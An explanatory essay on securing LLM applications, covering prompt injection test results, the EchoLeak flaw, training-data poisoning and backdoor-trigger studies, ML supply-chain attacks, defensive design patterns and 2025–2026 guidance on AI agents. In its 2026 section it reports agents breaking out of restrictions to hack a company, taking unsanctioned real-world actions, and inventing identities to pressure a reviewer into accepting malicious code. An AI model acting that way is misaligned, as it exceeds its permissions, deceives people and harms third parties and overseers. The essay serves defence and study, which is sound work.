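When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a filter passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, the stronger attacker succeeded only through the older model, and never with the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the comparison is not fair because the filter may have removed the most dangerous requests. Users also get the whole product, including the older model. Another recent model, Claude Opus 5, was itself vulnerable to the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without the safeguards and 18.21% with them, counting the requests passed to the older model.

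Anthropic regards Shade's conditions as generous to the attacker. A real attacker doesn't usually know the details of the target, and each attempt raises the chance of being noticed. But the browser attacks had not been adapted to the newer models, so the 0% does not show how the product would do against someone who kept adapting the attacks.

The figures improved during 2026. In February, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen had a 78.6% chance of getting through without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The table's equivalent figure for Fable 5.1 is 2 of 14 scenarios, or about 14%, both with and without safeguards. The two tests may have used different versions of the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus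 5 on every injection test.

Indirect injection was much harder to resist than direct injection in OpenAI's tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's October result for that model against direct attacks as 99.99%. The model fell 2.87 percentage points short of a perfect score on indirect attacks, hundreds of times its 0.01-point shortfall on direct ones. OpenAI's results are not comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different tests.

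In *FrontierBreach*, the security firm PromptArmor tested newer models on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, with five attempts at each case. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the most resistant model, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want low figures, and PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, has a reason to want high ones. But both found that some attacks succeeded against every leading model they tested.

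Flaws have also turned up in commercial products. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. An attacker could use indirect injection to extract data without the user doing anything, whereas the customer in the NCSC's bank example had to ask a question. EchoLeak is evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited the flaw.

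### Whether a low success rate is enough

A bank might reply that it doesn't need a cure, because it already loses money to fraud and its human staff can be tricked too. Steve Wilson of the security firm Exabeam similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine that defending AI agents was "far more like defending the humans inside an organization" than like securing ordinary software. Organisations accept that employees can be deceived, so they monitor them and limit the damage that any one of them can do.

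Simon Willison, quoted in Popular Science in 2023, objected that in security "99% filtering is a failing grade", because a determined attacker keeps trying until something gets through. An attack that rarely works can also do harm without repeated attempts on the same target, since, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If one attempt in a thousand worked against a bank's assistant, an attacker who sent the payment request to a million customers could expect about a thousand thefts.

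That calculation assumes nobody intervenes. A million identical payment requests would stand out, and the bank could block the attacker's account after the first few complaints. David C also recommended recording what the model does, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and early failures may reveal it. A low success rate gives the bank more failures to notice before a theft.

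David C's position is compatible with much of this. In the December post, he asks organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A shop can probably accept one bad answer in a thousand from a chatbot that recommends shoes, but a bank could not accept that rate from an assistant that can empty an account, unless something other than the model could stop the payment.

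## Building on an unfinished technology: the August 2023 advice on design

By August 2023, organisations in all sectors were considering building LLMs into their services. David C asked them to be as careful as they would be with a product or code library in beta, meaning one released for testing before it is finished. A firm might try such a product without letting it make transactions on a customer's behalf.

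Companies were already selling access to LLMs, but David C wrote that people's understanding of them was "still 'in beta'". The technical community did not fully know what LLMs could do or how attackers could exploit them, and he expected researchers to find weaknesses that nobody had foreseen.

LLMs were difficult partly because they fitted neither of the familiar ideas of AI. A few years earlier, people thought of machine learning as a way to tell whether a picture contained a cat. They had only a vague idea of artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, but expected to recognise it when they saw it. LLMs are still machine learning, but they showed some signs of more general ability, and their makers were trying to find out why. David C suggested treating them as "a third entity that we don't yet fully understand".

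A chatbot is harder to test than a cat detector. A tester can show the detector ten thousand labelled pictures and count its mistakes, each of which is only a wrong label. A chatbot accepts any text and can produce any text, so no list of test questions covers everything customers will type.

One weakness of the beta comparison is that a beta version normally leads to a finished release. But David C also thought prompt injection might have no fix, in which case waiting would not remove the risk.

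David C also warned about depending on LLM suppliers. Most organisations reach an LLM through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a supplier's model and receive the answer. The supplier can change the model, and prompts that used to work may stop working. For example, if a shop's software expects only "yes" or "no" and an updated model adds a polite explanation, the software may fail although the shop has changed nothing. A startup selling a service in 2023 might also no longer exist two years later. A firm can prepare by repeating its tests after every update and making sure it can switch to another model.

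### Worst cases and fixed rules

David C advised organisations to design systems so that they could accept the worst outcome of whatever they allowed the LLM application to do. Martin R suggested making that outcome less severe by putting a system of fixed rules on top of the model to block damaging actions, even when the model is prompted to take them.

A hypothetical online shop has 2,000 recent orders of £50 each and an assistant that can read them and refund any of them in full. The assistant also reads what customers write in the "reason for return" box, where an attacker could hide an instruction. In the worst case, the assistant refunds every order, a total of £100,000.

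| Rule outside the model | Most the shop could lose in a day |
|---|---|
| None | £100,000 |
| No refund above £20, and no more than £400 a day in total | £400 |
| The same limits for the assistant alone, with an employee approving any other refund | £400, plus any bad refunds the employee approves |
| An employee approves every refund | Only the bad refunds the employee approves |

The shop has to put the limit in its payment software. If it only writes "never refund more than £20" in the prompt, an injection may override the instruction. With the limit in the software, the shop can work out its maximum loss without knowing how often injections succeed.

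Human approval is less certain. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An employee who clicks "approve" on everything could bring the shop's loss back up to £100,000, so it makes sense to cap approved refunds too. In the version with £20 refunds and no employee, the rules also prevent an honest customer who is owed £50 from getting it through the assistant.

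A refund limit does not protect the customers' names and addresses in the orders. In the December 2025 post, David C recommended that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. He took this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. So while the shop's assistant handles a customer's message, it should be able to read only that customer's orders. It should not be able to grant a refund, because the customer can't.

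### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with a model before anyone builds an application on it. Martin R warned about data poisoning and cited research on how little of the training data an attacker needs to control.

That research, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), dealt mainly with collections of captioned images. Publishers of such collections often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, and each developer downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. That is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

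They also described an attack on collections that copy Wikipedia at predictable times. An attacker can edit a page just before the copy, and the edit stays in the training data even if a moderator removes it from Wikipedia minutes later.

Martin R wrote that the study demonstrated that it was feasible to poison extremely large models. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could get bad material into the data, but they relied largely on earlier research for the claim that poisoning 0.01% of it is often enough to do harm. They knew of no real attack of this kind on such a collection. They also proposed defences, such as checking a digital fingerprint of each file against the original, and the maintainers of six of the ten collections they studied adopted these checks.

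In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the effect on language models directly. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They added training documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish.

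The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew. If the number of documents needed stays the same, larger training sets give an attacker more places to plant them without adding work.

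The result has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and today's leading models may differ from those in the study. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples trained a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared.

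A shop that rents a model cannot inspect the training data, but it can still follow Martin R's advice to design the whole system so that a faulty model does not cause a catastrophe. A refund limit, for example, works the same way whether a bad decision comes from a customer's message or from poisoned training data.

### Familiar software failures

Much of Martin R's post is about standard software precautions rather than how models behave. Machine learning projects also use ordinary software, and developers in a hurry had been skipping these precautions.

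The first case was Pickle, a common way of saving a model to a file in the programming language Python. Opening a Pickle file can run any code in it, so a developer who downloads and opens a free model may run a stranger's code. Martin R's main advice was to use trusted sources and check the file against a known fingerprint or signature. Developers can also choose a safer format, such as safetensors, or scan the file, though a scanner may miss the most sophisticated attacks.

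In March 2023 researchers found a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects. The flaw let a remote attacker read any file on the machine running the MLflow server. MLflow's makers quickly released a fix, but it protected only users who installed it.

The other two cases involved software packages, ready-made components that developers download from public collections. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's main public collection under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. The real component was in PyTorch's own collection, but installation tools normally gave priority to Python's main collection, so many people installed the malicious package, which was built to extract sensitive information from their machines. Developers can guard against this by knowing which components their software depends on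 and where each one comes from.

A package called chatgpt-api exploited the excitement about chatbots and contained code to steal users' login details. Here too, the precaution is to check who published a package before running it. Martin R added that attackers now seemed to be using LLMs to find good names for such fakes.

### From advice to standards and designs

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. It became the basis for TS 104 223, a specification from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. David C matched the December 2025 advice on prompt injection to this specification. The advice first covers making developers aware of the problem, then design.

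David C now described the worst case more precisely, saying that an organisation whose LLM can use tools should imagine giving an attacker direct access to them. The post also put more weight on "deterministic" safeguards, which apply fixed rules without relying on an LLM's judgement, than on keeping hostile text away from the model. In 2023 Martin R had offered such rules as "a simple example" of secure design.

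By then researchers had worked out how to build whole applications on this principle. David C recommended a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, and the one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which explains the earlier design and several others. The principle in the second paper is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

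An employee might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. In the design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the model first writes a short program to read the calendar, have another model tidy the text, and email the result to the boss's address. The model finishes the program before the calendar is opened, so a hostile calendar entry can change the wording of the email but cannot add a step or send the email to someone else. A simpler version uses a fixed list of steps instead of a program.

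Another design uses two models. The first can operate tools but never receives untrusted text, while the second processes that text but has no tools. If the second model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a label, which the first model can use without receiving the address itself. To sort files, an application can give each one to a separate model that may only answer whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause its own misclassification but cannot affect how the application treats the others.

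Developers can set even tighter limits on a customer service chatbot by letting it only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as finding the customer's last order or pointing to the password settings, without reading the results. An application can also delete the customer's message after turning it into a database search, so that a demand for a huge discount on a car is removed before the model writes its reply.

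All of these designs make an assistant less useful. The researchers say the designs deliberately prevent it from handling arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Some harm also remains possible, such as from a false schedule sent to the right person.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

Meanwhile, companies were selling the general-purpose agents that these researchers doubted. On 1 May 2026 the NCSC and agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

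One of the agencies' hypothetical cases resembles the shop example. An agent handles customer support tickets, and the company connects a third-party scheduling component to it without checking what the component can access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the system checked permissions only at the start, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommended checking permissions for each action, separating agents from one another and requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions.

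They also considered harm without an attacker. An agent whose goal is to keep a computer running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The August 2023 posts did not discuss this kind of failure, but the worst-case rule covers it, since an agent without permission to change the update settings cannot turn updates off for any reason.

There were real examples that summer. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restrictions and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026). Later that month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own security tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project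 and invented identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had given them internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against hacking. It had not forbidden other uses of the internet, and its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents used connections that AISI had already allowed, so they did not break out of the test environment.

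The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after these and other incidents, and said that formal guidance would replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency asked organisations to decide first how much independence an agent needs. Each agent should then run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls what it can reach. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the agency's four levels of network access:

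1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

AISI's agents had been at the first level. Heaton points out that network limits matter even for an agent that can only read. If it can see private data, read a hostile web page and make outside connections, text on the page may cause it to put the data in the next web address it visits.

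Much of the detail was new since 2023. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the guidance says each agent should have its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's, and login credentials that expire as soon as practicable. Organisations should keep records of what agents do and always be able to "pull the plug", which may mean cutting network connections as well as stopping the program. The NCSC also warned that an agent might find and exploit weaknesses in its own sandbox, so it recommended several layers of isolation. Martin R's fixed rules were meant to restrain a model that someone had misled, and an agent that looks for ways around them would test them harder.

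### The cost of caution

This caution has drawbacks. An assistant that must ask before every refund saves the shop little work, and a firm that keeps AI away from anything important may fall behind its competitors. Strict rules may also drive staff to unapproved tools, which the employer can't control. Think Digital Partners' *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises* (2026) quotes a warning that employees are already deploying agents outside their organisations' governance. The NCSC explains shadow AI by saying that staff adopt tools faster than employers can assess them, which suggests that slow approval plays a part, though the warning doesn't prove that caution is the cause.

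The NCSC accepts that agents can bring significant benefits, but in *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted, it advises organisations to "start small". They should begin with a closely limited trial on a clearly defined task and expand it as confidence grows. They should also ask whether the task needs AI, or whether they could simplify or drop the process instead.

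This is a good answer for the shop, which could let its assistant track parcels first, then make £20 refunds, and raise the limit if the records show few mistakes. Staff would have an approved tool from the start. The answer is less useful to a firm that wants agents mainly for sensitive work, because the May guidance restricts them to low-risk tasks however well the trial goes. The August advice was less restrictive. It covered agents with considerable independence, including some with access to live systems, and recommended human oversight and technically enforced limits where the risks were higher.
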